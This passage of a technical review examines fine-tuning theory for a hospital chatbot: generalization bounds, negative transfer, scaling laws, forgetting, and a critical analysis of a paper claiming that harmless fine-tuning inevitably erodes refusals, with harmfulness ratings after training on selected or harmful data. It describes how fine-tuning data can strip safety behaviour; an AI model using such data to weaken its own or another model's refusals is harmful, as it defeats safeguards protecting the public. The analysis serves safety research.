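Suppose the hospital adapts a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16, using 10,000 consultations. LoRA trains 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives about 3.6. The error can't exceed 1, so before constants the formula gives the hospital no useful guarantee. Getting the term down to 0.1 would take about 13 million consultations. This is also a very small adaptation. Guo adapts two matrices in each of 32 layers, which makes the term eight times larger.

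Guo gives a more favorable figure for a similar case, about 0.18 for 2,000 documents at the same rank and width. The formula gives about 8 for that case, even for one matrix, so the omitted constants would have to reduce it by a factor of about 45 to reach 0.18.

Guo also reports bounds for three Llama-2 models, on a scale where 1 is the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. Counting each document as one example gives bounds from 1.07 to 1.15, which are worse than guessing. Counting each token instead lowers them to between 0.82 and 0.92, though this needs care because neighbouring tokens are far from independent. At rank 64 the bound rises back above 1. Even the best bound, 0.82, guarantees little, since it corresponds to a perplexity of about 7,000, the same as picking at random from 7,000 tokens at every step.

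Theorists call a bound vacuous when it exceeds what anyone could have known without it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) blames the problem largely on the immense number of weights, and obtains non-vacuous bounds for the choice of a prompt instead. Other work keeps the weights but finds ways to count fewer of them:

- *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) uses compression. If a short file can describe what training produced, training chose among relatively few possibilities, and a good score is less likely to be luck.
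- For models trained by reinforcement learning, LoRA doesn't compress enough. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) turns to TinyLoRA, a method that can reduce the whole update to a single trained number. With one trained number, the term in the hospital's example would fall from 3.6 to 0.01, if so small an update could teach the model the task.
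- *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reaches 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small with 200,000 calibration samples, against 15.62 bits for random guessing. With 32,000 samples the bound is 20.11 bits.
- *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) includes a test on a language model, but trains only a classification layer on top of it, to detect hate speech. The bounds loosen as the part being certified gets deeper.

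There may be a limit to how far better proofs can tighten these bounds. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) derives a LoRA bound from how much information the trained matrices can hold about the data, and this bound also grows with the rank and the width of the layers. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) studies LoRA with random factors and shows that, for rank r and N training examples, the gap between training and test performance shrinks at a rate of √r/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also constructs a case in which the gap is that large, up to constant factors.

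A model can have a small gap between its training and test error and still be inaccurate. If it gets 30% of its training examples wrong and 30% of new ones wrong, the gap is zero. *Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) adapted an image model to a new set of pictures in several ways, and full fine-tuning produced both the smallest gap and the worst test accuracy.

The hospital can get a much simpler guarantee by keeping 1,000 consultations out of training and testing the finished model on them. By a standard inequality, the true error rate on consultations of that kind then lies within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured rate, with 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size. However, this requires training the model first, and the hospital was hoping to learn something about its performance before then.

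### When transfer does harm

Sometimes the honest forecast is that the source will make things worse. Let A(S, T) be the model that a training method produces from source knowledge S and target data T, and A(∅, T) the model it produces from the target data alone. Negative transfer occurs when

ε_T(A(S, T)) > ε_T(A(∅, T))

that is, when the learner would have made fewer errors on the target without the source. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, express the benefit as a fraction of the pretrained network's performance:

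(performance with pretraining − performance from random weights) / performance with pretraining

If a pretrained network reaches 80% accuracy and one trained from random weights reaches 84%, the result is −0.05.

It is easy to check whether transfer helped or harmed performance after training both models, but much harder to know in advance when it will become harmful. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) associates negative transfer with dissimilar source tasks and incompatible knowledge, but that description doesn't include a threshold. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning Under Distribution Shifts* (Wu, 2025) lists a rigorous definition of the boundary between helpful and harmful transfer among the field's open questions.

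Upper bounds on error can't show whether the source helps or harms performance on the new task. Suppose theory guarantees an error of at most 0.40 with the source and at most 0.30 without it. The actual errors could still be 0.10 and 0.25, in which case the source helps a great deal. Proving harm would require a lower bound on the error with the source that exceeds an upper bound on the error without it, and the available bounds are far too loose for that.

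In one simplified case, theory shows where pretraining stops helping. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) includes shallow networks that learn a rule described by a list of numbers, θ_S for the source task and θ_T for the target task. The number of examples needed depends on the size of θ_T when training from scratch, and on the distance from θ_S to θ_T when fine-tuning. Suppose each rule is a single number and θ_T is 1. Starting from 0.8 leaves a distance of 0.2, so pretraining greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Starting from −1 leaves a distance of 2, so on this measure starting from zero, at a distance of 1, would be better. But nobody can calculate the distance beforehand, because θ_T is what training is supposed to find. For a task like answering patients' questions, no one even knows how to write down a θ_T.

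The boundary between good and bad transfer also depends on the amount of target data, the training method, and what the learner is trying to improve. A poorly matched source may help when there are only 50 target examples but hurt when there are a million. Compared with the starting model, the medical fine-tuning in *SafeTune* made almost no difference to exam scores but clearly harmed refusals. Anyone drawing a single boundary would therefore have to specify which outcome it applies to.

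### Scoring candidates without training them

A transferability metric is a quick way to score candidate models without fine-tuning them, and it might predict which will adapt well even if theory can't. *Which Model to Transfer?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a good metric as one whose scores correlate strongly with the models' accuracy after transfer. Some metrics measure how well a network's internal features separate the classes of the new task, and some estimate how likely the new labels are given those features. Others measure the distance between the source and target images, regardless of the task.

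Sorkhei and colleagues propose something much older, the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 labelled X-rays and several pretrained image networks. For each network it would do the following:

1. Set aside 2,000 of the X-rays at random, leaving 8,000 for reference.
2. Run all 10,000 through the network, without changing its weights, and record the list of numbers (the features) it produces for each image.
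3. For each of the 2,000, find the 200 reference images with the most similar features, and predict the most common label among them.
4. Take the share of correct predictions as the network's score.

If images with the same diagnosis already lie close together in the network's features, fine-tuning has less to change. To predict the benefit of pretraining, the hospital can also score the same network with random weights and compare the two scores using the formula for relative benefit above.

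Sorkhei and colleagues compared this with 23 existing metrics in more than 42,000 experiments, using 16 image datasets and 11 network designs. They fine-tuned the networks, ranked them by actual performance, and compared that ranking with each metric's. Their agreement score is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, and it gives more weight to ranking the best models correctly.

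The older metrics performed inconsistently across settings. GBC was the best of them at predicting final accuracy when both the images and the task changed, but among the weakest when only the images changed. LogME and H-score showed the opposite pattern. PACTran, which is based on a PAC-Bayes bound, was the best older metric for predicting the benefit of pretraining in the main test, but its predictions correlated negatively with the results when only the images changed. Nearest neighbours was the only method with a positive correlation in every setting.

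Positive agreement can still be too weak to be useful. When the choice was between network designs, agreement on final accuracy was 0.93 for a dataset of scenes but 0.31 for aerial photographs. On APTOS, the medical dataset, it was 0.47, and three of the older metrics did better, though one only barely. Agreement on the benefit of pretraining for APTOS was 0.08, so a hospital with that dataset would have learned almost nothing about which design gained most from pretraining.

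Wang and colleagues find little consensus about which metric is most reliable. They cite an evaluation of hundreds of thousands of transfers in which the best metric depended on the models, the datasets and even the evaluation procedure. A new comparison could therefore displace nearest neighbours too, though the method is simple and has fewer settings to get wrong.

The larger limitation for the hospital's chatbot is that Sorkhei and colleagues experimented only with sorting images into classes. A reply to a patient doesn't belong to a class, and two good replies may share hardly any words. Yang and Park's experiments on pretraining seeds are also a reason for caution, since they could identify only about half of the networks that later did well, even with their best measurement.

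### Extrapolating from small training runs

The alternative is to do a little of the fine-tuning and extrapolate. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to results at several sizes and extend to a size they haven't tried. For pretraining, a common form is

L(D) = E + B/D^β

where D is the amount of data, E is a floor the loss can't go below, and B and β come from fitting the curve to experiments.

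Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) applied the method to fine-tuning in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and calculated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. When Python was scarce, this additional amount grew roughly as D_F^0.18 × N^0.38, where D_F is the size of the fine-tuning set and N the number of weights. With the same fine-tuning set, pretraining therefore replaced about 2.4 times as much Python for a model ten times larger. When Python was plentiful, small pretrained models could end up worse than models trained from scratch, an effect known as negative transfer.

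For choosing between models, the simple curve has a flaw. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found that the loss often falls slowly over the first examples and only later settles into the expected pattern. They added a term for this:

L(D) = E + B/(D_l + D^β)

D_l represents the data that pretraining has in effect already supplied. While D^β is small compared with D_l, adding examples makes little difference, so the curve is nearly flat. The curve closely follows the ordinary law once D^β is much larger than D_l.

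Two invented models, both with E = 1 and β = 0.5, show why this matters. Model A has B = 20 and D_l = 10, and model B has B = 60 and D_l = 90.

| Fine-tuning examples | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.18 | 1.32 |

A hospital that compared the models on 100 examples would pick model B, the worse choice for its 10,000 consultations. The simple curve would also mislead the hospital. When fitted to model B's losses at 100 and 400 examples, with the floor known, it predicts a loss of 1.44 at 10,000, but the true value is 1.32.

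Lin and colleagues' selection method fine-tunes each candidate on small subsets and extrapolates from the runs past the bend. They report that it finds a nearly optimal model using hundreds of times less compute than fine-tuning every candidate in full, while some other selection methods ranked the models backwards. It still has to fine-tune every candidate several times. And if the bend comes later than the largest subset the hospital can use, the small runs provide little information about performance beyond it.

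Such laws may also carry over poorly from one setting to another. In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted joint laws for model size and fine-tuning data, and found that the best fine-tuning method depended heavily on the task and the amount of data. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing results on predicting task performance from pretraining loss. They found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Their data concern pretraining at different scales, so they don't refute the rectified law, but they show the risk of trusting a curve that nobody has tested on the task in question.

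### Average error and rare inputs

Suppose one of these tools correctly predicted that the hospital's adapted model would answer exactly 5% of patients' messages poorly. The hospital would still not know whether the model would refuse to help someone plan a poisoning. Average error, like average loss, barely reflects rare cases. If one message in 5,000 is such a request, answering all of them instead of refusing adds only 0.02 percentage points to the error rate. If the consultations contain no such requests, how the model would respond to them does not affect the error rate at all.

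If the hospital treats harmful requests as the target and the consultations as the source, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is vacuous. A classifier can tell a question about blood pressure from a request for a poison almost every time, so half the divergence is close to 1. Reweighting doesn't help either, because the method that Breitholtz and Johansson found most practical relies on every kind of target input also appearing in the source, and routine consultations contain no requests for a poison.

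The hospital could label requests as harmful or harmless and use nearest neighbours to check whether the starting model's features separate them. A high score would show that the model can tell the two apart, but not that it will still refuse the harmful ones after fine-tuning. Accuracy metrics weren't designed to forecast a loss of safety, though researchers have begun to design scores that forecast it directly.

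Testing the finished model on 1,000 harmful requests does give a guarantee, with the same margin of 4.3 points as before, but only for requests drawn in the same way as those in the test. The guarantee doesn't hold for requests the testers didn't think of, which are the ones people look for when they want to get around a model's refusals.

One of Wu's open questions is whether there is an inherent trade-off between accuracy on the target and trustworthiness. Bounds on average error can't settle this, because two adapted models can have the same error on consultations and treat every harmful request differently. The models differ in how fine-tuning on consultations changed weights that also handle requests not found in any consultation.

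## How fine-tuning moves a model's weights and features

A theory can predict when training on consultations will disturb a model's refusals only if it describes how the weights change and what else depends on them. The simplest theory assumes that the weights change very little.

### The linear picture

Let θ₀ be the starting weights, θ the weights after some training, and f one of the model's outputs, such as its score for a particular word. If θ is close to θ₀, then for any input x

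f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x), measured at the starting weights, lists how much the output would change for a small change in each weight. The output is still a complicated function of x, but it is now linear in the weights, so fine-tuning has an exact solution.

The solution depends on how strongly two inputs share weights. The neural tangent kernel measures this:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

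A training step on x′ changes the output on x by the step size times the remaining error on x′ times the kernel k(x, x′), which is the dot product of the output's gradients on the two inputs. Suppose a model has only two weights, with gradient (3, 1) for a consultation and (0, 2) for a request for a poison. The kernel is 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, so training on the consultation also shifts the answer to the request. If the request's gradient were (−1, 3), the kernel would be zero and the answer would stay the same.

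With squared error and a penalty σ on large changes, training on inputs X with target outputs Y gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) [K(X, X) + σI]⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the starting model and K holds the kernel values between the inputs in brackets. Statisticians call this kernel regression. If it described real fine-tuning accurately, the hospital could calculate the new answer to any request before training anything.

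The formula fails once the weights have moved far enough to change the gradients. To prevent this, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss. It proves that after training time t, the distance of the weights θ from their starting values θ₀ is then below a constant times (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. This bound levels off at the constant divided by λ, while the bound without a penalty keeps growing with t.

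The experiments used LoRA on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced the distance from 0.96 to 0.35 and left accuracy at about 79.6%. Raising λ to 50 reduced the distance only slightly more, to 0.28, but accuracy dropped to 74.6%. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the same strong penalty lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

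Penalizing distance from the pretrained model did not always make the fine-tuned model more linear. On SST-2, the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear version was 2.79 without a penalty, rose to 3.40 with a light penalty (λ = 0.1), and fell to 1.71 with the strongest.

The same paper tries to predict performance from the kernel's condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. CoLA had the highest condition number and the lowest accuracy of four tasks, but it may just be harder. The condition number was much less informative within a task. For Yelp reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which weights the researchers trained, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%.

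*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves that the linear formula holds around pretrained weights if the network is wide enough. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. In this theory, stopping early has about the same effect as penalising distance from the pretrained weights, and longer training lets approximation errors build up, which may explain why a few passes through the data are usually enough.

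One prediction is that tasks whose kernel eigenvalues fall off faster should need fewer training examples. In tests on GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, three regression tasks ranked as predicted, and so did a separate group of three classification tasks. These are only six tasks, and they also differ in difficulty.

A more basic limitation is that the proof keeps the pretrained weights close to the random weights from which pretraining began. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel then depends only on the network's design, so pretraining supplies a good starting function but doesn't reshape the kernel. That description doesn't fit Yang and Park's networks, which learned maps of the same cities with varying quality and later differed greatly in what they could learn.

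The linear picture offers an explanation of why merging works. If outputs are linear in the weights, adding two task vectors adds their effects, and the merged model performs both tasks as long as neither vector changes the outputs on the other task's inputs. Sun and Raskutti derive this condition for orthogonal tasks, whose kernels don't overlap. In their GPT-Neo tests, merging also worked for some tasks with correlated vectors, so orthogonality is apparently not necessary in practice.

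### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting image models: full fine-tuning, which changes the pretrained features, and linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new output layer, the head. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate on images like those in training, but about 7 points less accurate on shifted images, such as sketches in place of photographs.

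A model with three weights shows how this happens. Its prediction is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are pretrained features and v is the head. Both features start at 1 and the right answer is x₁ + x₂, so the ideal head is v = 1, but a new head starts at a random value, say 0.2. x₂ is always zero in the training data, and x₁ is always zero in the shifted data.

Linear probing raises v to 1, which is right for both kinds of data. Full fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1, which with small steps happens at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.26. The training data never involve b₂, so it stays at 1. The head v has been fitted to the larger b₁ and is too small for b₂, so the model predicts 0.79 times the right answer on shifted data.

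Full fine-tuning can still do better on the task, because a head alone cannot make up for features that the pretrained network lacks. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the head first and then all the weights. In the example, v would already be 1 when training began to change the features, so there would be no error left to change b₁. In their experiments, this method scored about 10 points higher than ordinary full fine-tuning on shifted images and slightly higher on unshifted ones.

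Most fine-tuning of chat models keeps the pretrained output layer, so no random head triggers the distortion. But training can still change a shared part of the network to suit the training inputs, while features for other inputs do not adjust to match. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds a related effect in a simple model that chooses a single word. Every training answer is correct, but the answers also have a style, and fitting that style moves the boundary between meanings that the model had learned earlier. The linear theory explains little about such damage. Sun and Raskutti cover a pretrained network with a new random head, but only where the kernel hardly changes.

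### Forgetting

When a model loses old abilities during new training, researchers call it forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting if the loss is drastic. Since 2025, much of the debate has been about whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They used either reinforcement learning or supervised training, and tried dozens of settings for each. Among models with the same score on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their performance on older benchmarks. The supervised models lost a good deal, most of all after training on mathematics.

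Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can lead a model to favour different correct answers. Suppose the starting model gives correct answer A with probability 0.5, correct answer B with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally, so in the ideal case it removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B, which raises A to 0.625 and B to 0.375. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that contains only B pushes the model towards giving B every time.

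KL divergence, an average log ratio of probabilities, measures how far each new model has moved from the old one. Taken from the new model to the old, it is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 for reinforcement learning and ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 for the supervised model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, that of all the fully correct models, reinforcement learning ends at the one with the smallest such divergence.

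In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to name a digit of the right parity, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of an even one. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers also calculated which correct labels required the least divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that, at least in this network, the choice of training answers affects forgetting more than the algorithm does.

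In the language models, the same measure explained 71%. The theory also differs slightly from the measurement, because the theorem is about minimising the divergence from new to old, while the best predictor is the divergence from old to new.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Their tests of old abilities included two safety benchmarks. They attribute the advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers that the model being trained has just produced. Removing the explicit penalty on KL divergence made little difference in most cases. Models also forgot much less under supervised fine-tuning when they generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

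In Chen and colleagues' mathematical model, reinforcement learning does not always preserve old knowledge better than supervised training. When they represented a language model as a single bell curve, reinforcement learning lost slightly more old knowledge than supervised training did, 0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used separate curves for old and new knowledge, supervised training lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning lost almost nothing. They think the second case is closer to real language models.

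Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that supervised fine-tuning has to make a model forget. They repeated earlier experiments with lower learning rates, which make each correction to the weights smaller, and with smaller batches, so that the model still took enough steps to learn. For tool use on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, these settings lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but raised the score on old abilities by 9.27 points. When they repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from supervised fine-tuning, the model did as well on the new task as with reinforcement learning and lost essentially none of its old abilities.

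Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that the model then fell short on the new task, but they trained it on answers the starting model had written. Most of Joshi and colleagues' comparisons are with a self-distillation method, not reinforcement learning. So supervised fine-tuning does cause more forgetting under many common settings, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that it necessarily does.

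The hospital could lower its learning rate with little downside, but it should measure the benefit carefully. Joshi and colleagues average scores across nine categories of old abilities, only two of which concern safety. If the refusal score fell by 9 points and the other eight scores didn't change, the average would fall by only 1 point.

Other results complicate the case for reinforcement learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning lost abilities even on the prompts used to train them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that forgetting in supervised training depends on how well the teacher suits the student. Training on answers written by a Qwen model did much less damage to another Qwen model than to a Gemma model. On one test of difficult science questions, the supervised Qwen model even scored higher than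 the ones trained by reinforcement learning.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared how supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the inside of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. They looked for the attention heads (the parts that move information between words) that its answers to chemistry questions depended on. Of the 297 heads they found in the starting model, supervised fine-tuning kept about 52% and reinforcement learning about 68%. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its old abilities, although its outputs had moved further from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence.

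That result isn't a direct counterexample to Shenfeld and colleagues, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on the old tasks, while the proposed law concerns the new task. They also used chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, to identify the heads, so the overlap doesn't show that the components behind older abilities remained intact. And their reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the experiment shows what happens when reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning, not when it replaces it.

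### LoRA and full fine-tuning inside the weights

Two adapted models can score the same and still have very different weights. Any weight matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Full fine-tuning can change all of these directions a little, while a rank-16 LoRA update is limited to 16 directions.

Suppose full fine-tuning and rank-16 LoRA each change a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by the same total amount s (measured by the Frobenius norm), spread evenly over the directions each can change. Full fine-tuning changes each of its 4,096 directions by s/√4096 = s/64. LoRA changes each of its 16 directions by s/√16 = s/4, which is 16 times as much. Real updates aren't spread evenly, but LoRA's concentration of the change in fewer directions has visible effects.

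In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found that after LoRA, the weight matrices contained strong new directions that resembled none of the strong directions in the starting model. They called these intruder dimensions, and did not find them after full fine-tuning. When they weakened the intruder dimensions in a fine-tuned model, it became better at predicting text like that used in pretraining and lost little performance on the new task. So intruder dimensions cause much of the forgetting from LoRA, although LoRA usually causes less forgetting overall than full fine-tuning.

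Some claims about weight changes depend on how the computer stores numbers. Earlier research had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a compact number format that rounds very small changes to zero. With a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

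### A theory of safety loss through curvature

None of these findings explains why harmless data affects refusals in particular. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning starts in a safe direction and then curves into a dangerous one.

They define an aligned skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by a set of prompts with ideal responses. The loss of the skill is the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to those responses. They assume that the starting model already matches the ideal exactly. For a small change Δ in the weights, the loss is then about

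½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix,

F = average of ∇log π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ

Here π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, and the average is over the skill's prompts and the starting model's own responses. F measures how strongly a small weight change in each direction affects the output probabilities. If F is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of 0.1 has an effect of 0.5 in the first and 0.00005 in the second.

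Assuming a perfect starting model simplifies the mathematics, but it also means that any change in the skill counts as a loss. The theory therefore can't describe the UltraMedical models, which became safer after medical fine-tuning.

Experiments show that harmless fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals. This should almost never happen if fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction and refusals are sensitive to movement in only a few directions. In a model with n weights and d sensitive directions, about d/n of the squared movement would fall in the sensitive directions. With 1.7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is less than one part in a million.

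Real updates aren't random. The simplest explanation would be that they point partly into the sensitive directions from the first step. Springer and colleagues focus on the less obvious case, in which the updates don't point into those directions at first.

An example with two weights illustrates this idea. Let x be a weight that the new task needs and s a weight that controls refusals, both starting at zero, and let fine-tuning minimise −x + cxs. At first the gradient moves only x, but the gradient for s is cx, so training starts to move s too as x grows. After a short time t, x ≈ t and s ≈ −ct²/2. If the drop in refusals is ½λs², it is about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

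The general version is the Alignment Instability Condition. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, H the matrix of its second derivatives, and P the projection onto the d most sensitive directions of F. The condition has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most ε, a small number.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first step almost avoids the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
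3. **Curvature coupling.** The bend in the path leads into them: ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ.

In the example, d = 1, ε = 0 and γ = c√λ. Springer and colleagues cite pruning experiments that support the first part. Removing a chosen 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had very little effect.

For training in very small steps, the path of the weights is

θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

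Applying the three parts of the condition to this gives a lower limit on the drift into sensitive directions:

‖F^½ P(θ(t) − θ₀)‖ ≥ ½γt² − εt − terms of order t³

Half the square of the first term is γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues conclude from this that the loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. They call the loss of alignment structurally inevitable under the condition, and argue that defences will fail if they only steer the first steps away from sensitive directions.

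### Does the t⁴ law follow?

The lower bound on the drift is negative until t = 2ε/γ, so it guarantees nothing before then. The full proof multiplies ε by √λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F, which makes the delay longer. With γ = 1, ε = 0.01 and λ_max = 100, the bound is negative until t = 0.2, rather than t = 0.02 as in the main text.

The limit also becomes useless once the t³ terms outgrow the t² term. If those terms are at most Ct³, the limit is useful over some interval only when γ² > 16C√λ_max·ε. Springer and colleagues state the t⁴ law for all times from zero up to some t₀, but their proof uses it only once the t² term dominates and doesn't show that this happens early enough.

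The proof has a second problem even when ε is zero, because the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ leaves out terms of order ‖Δ‖³. The weights move only as t² in the sensitive directions, so the formula gives a value of order t⁴. But their total movement is proportional to t, so the omitted terms can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. If γ = 1 and the omitted terms are as large as t³, then at t = 0.1 the lower bound is 0.0000125 − 0.001, which is negative. In the appendix, this bound is still written as if it grew like t⁴.

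A small change to the two-weight example shows that this gap matters. Let the probability of refusing depend on s + ½cx² instead of on s alone. The extra term has no slope at x = 0, so F is the same as before, and so are g, H and γ. All three parts of the condition hold with ε = 0. But as training proceeds, the growth of x now cancels the drift of s:

s + ½cx² ≈ −½ct² + ½ct² = 0

The remainder is of order t⁴, and the loss depends on its square, so the loss is of order t⁸. The condition therefore does not guarantee the t⁴ law.

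Such a cancellation would be a coincidence in real networks, and curvature could still cause drift in many of them. But a correct theorem would also need a condition on how the model's output probabilities curve along the path.

The appendices don't close the gap. One appendix lets the sensitive directions rotate during training, which subtracts a further ρt² from the drift. Springer and colleagues then require γ > ρ, but their inequality needs γ > 2ρ, and the t³ term remains. Another appendix replaces the perfect starting model with a weaker assumption, but it assumes the quadratic lower bound outright, with the same cubic error.

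### Tests on two models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven small datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Another language model then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the average ratings.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
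| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

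Springer and colleagues report that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LLaMA's harmfulness score was 1.10 after LoRA training on summaries or maths problems, compared with 1.11 before. Training on the same maths problems raised Qwen's score above 3.4 with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Whether a dataset makes a model more harmful must therefore also depend on the starting model, and probably on the training settings. Springer and colleagues used one learning rate for each model, and gave LoRA three passes through the data but full fine-tuning only one. Given Joshi and colleagues' findings on forgetting, these tests would be worth repeating with lower learning rates.

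To check for low-rank sensitivity, they estimated F separately for each weight matrix from 100 safe responses, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Part of this result would occur in any model, because if each response supplies one gradient, as in their definition, an average over 100 of them has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, and at least 3,996 of the 4,096 must be zero. The sharp fall among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence of low-rank sensitivity.

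They then calculated an overlap score for each adapted model:

overlap score = (R ΔW)ᵀ F (R ΔW)

ΔW is the change in a weight matrix written out as a list, and R is the same random compression. A high score means that fine-tuning moved the weights in directions that safe responses are sensitive to.

After full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the two sets of bad advice and the openly harmful answers than for the three ordinary datasets. But the 100 selected Alpaca instructions scored about the same as ordinary data, even though other researchers had chosen them because they weaken safety, and fine-tuning on them raised LLaMA's harmfulness rating to 3.70. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random compression added noise, or that Alpaca is more varied than the other datasets.

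With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. They suspect intruder dimensions, which could make the starting model's F a poor guide to the adapted one. They also suggest that LoRA may strengthen the curvature effect, which the score doesn't measure. They tested neither explanation. The score is of little use so far to a hospital that uses LoRA because full fine-tuning is too expensive.

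Even where the score works, it doesn't show that curvature is responsible. It measures the total change in the weights, so it would be just as high if fine-tuning had moved them in the sensitive directions from the first step. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure Pg and PHg at the start of training, and Springer and colleagues think calculating PHg takes too much compute for now. Researchers also can't compute the score before training, because it requires ΔW, but they could use it to flag a finished model before testing its answers.

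Shenfeld and colleagues had tried a similar measure in their digit experiment. Change in the weights, weighted by the Fisher matrix for the old task, explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, far less than the 96% for KL divergence on the new task. One likely reason is that the Fisher matrix describes only small movements around the starting weights, and they trained the network until it stopped improving. Changes in the network's internal activity explained 52% to 55%.

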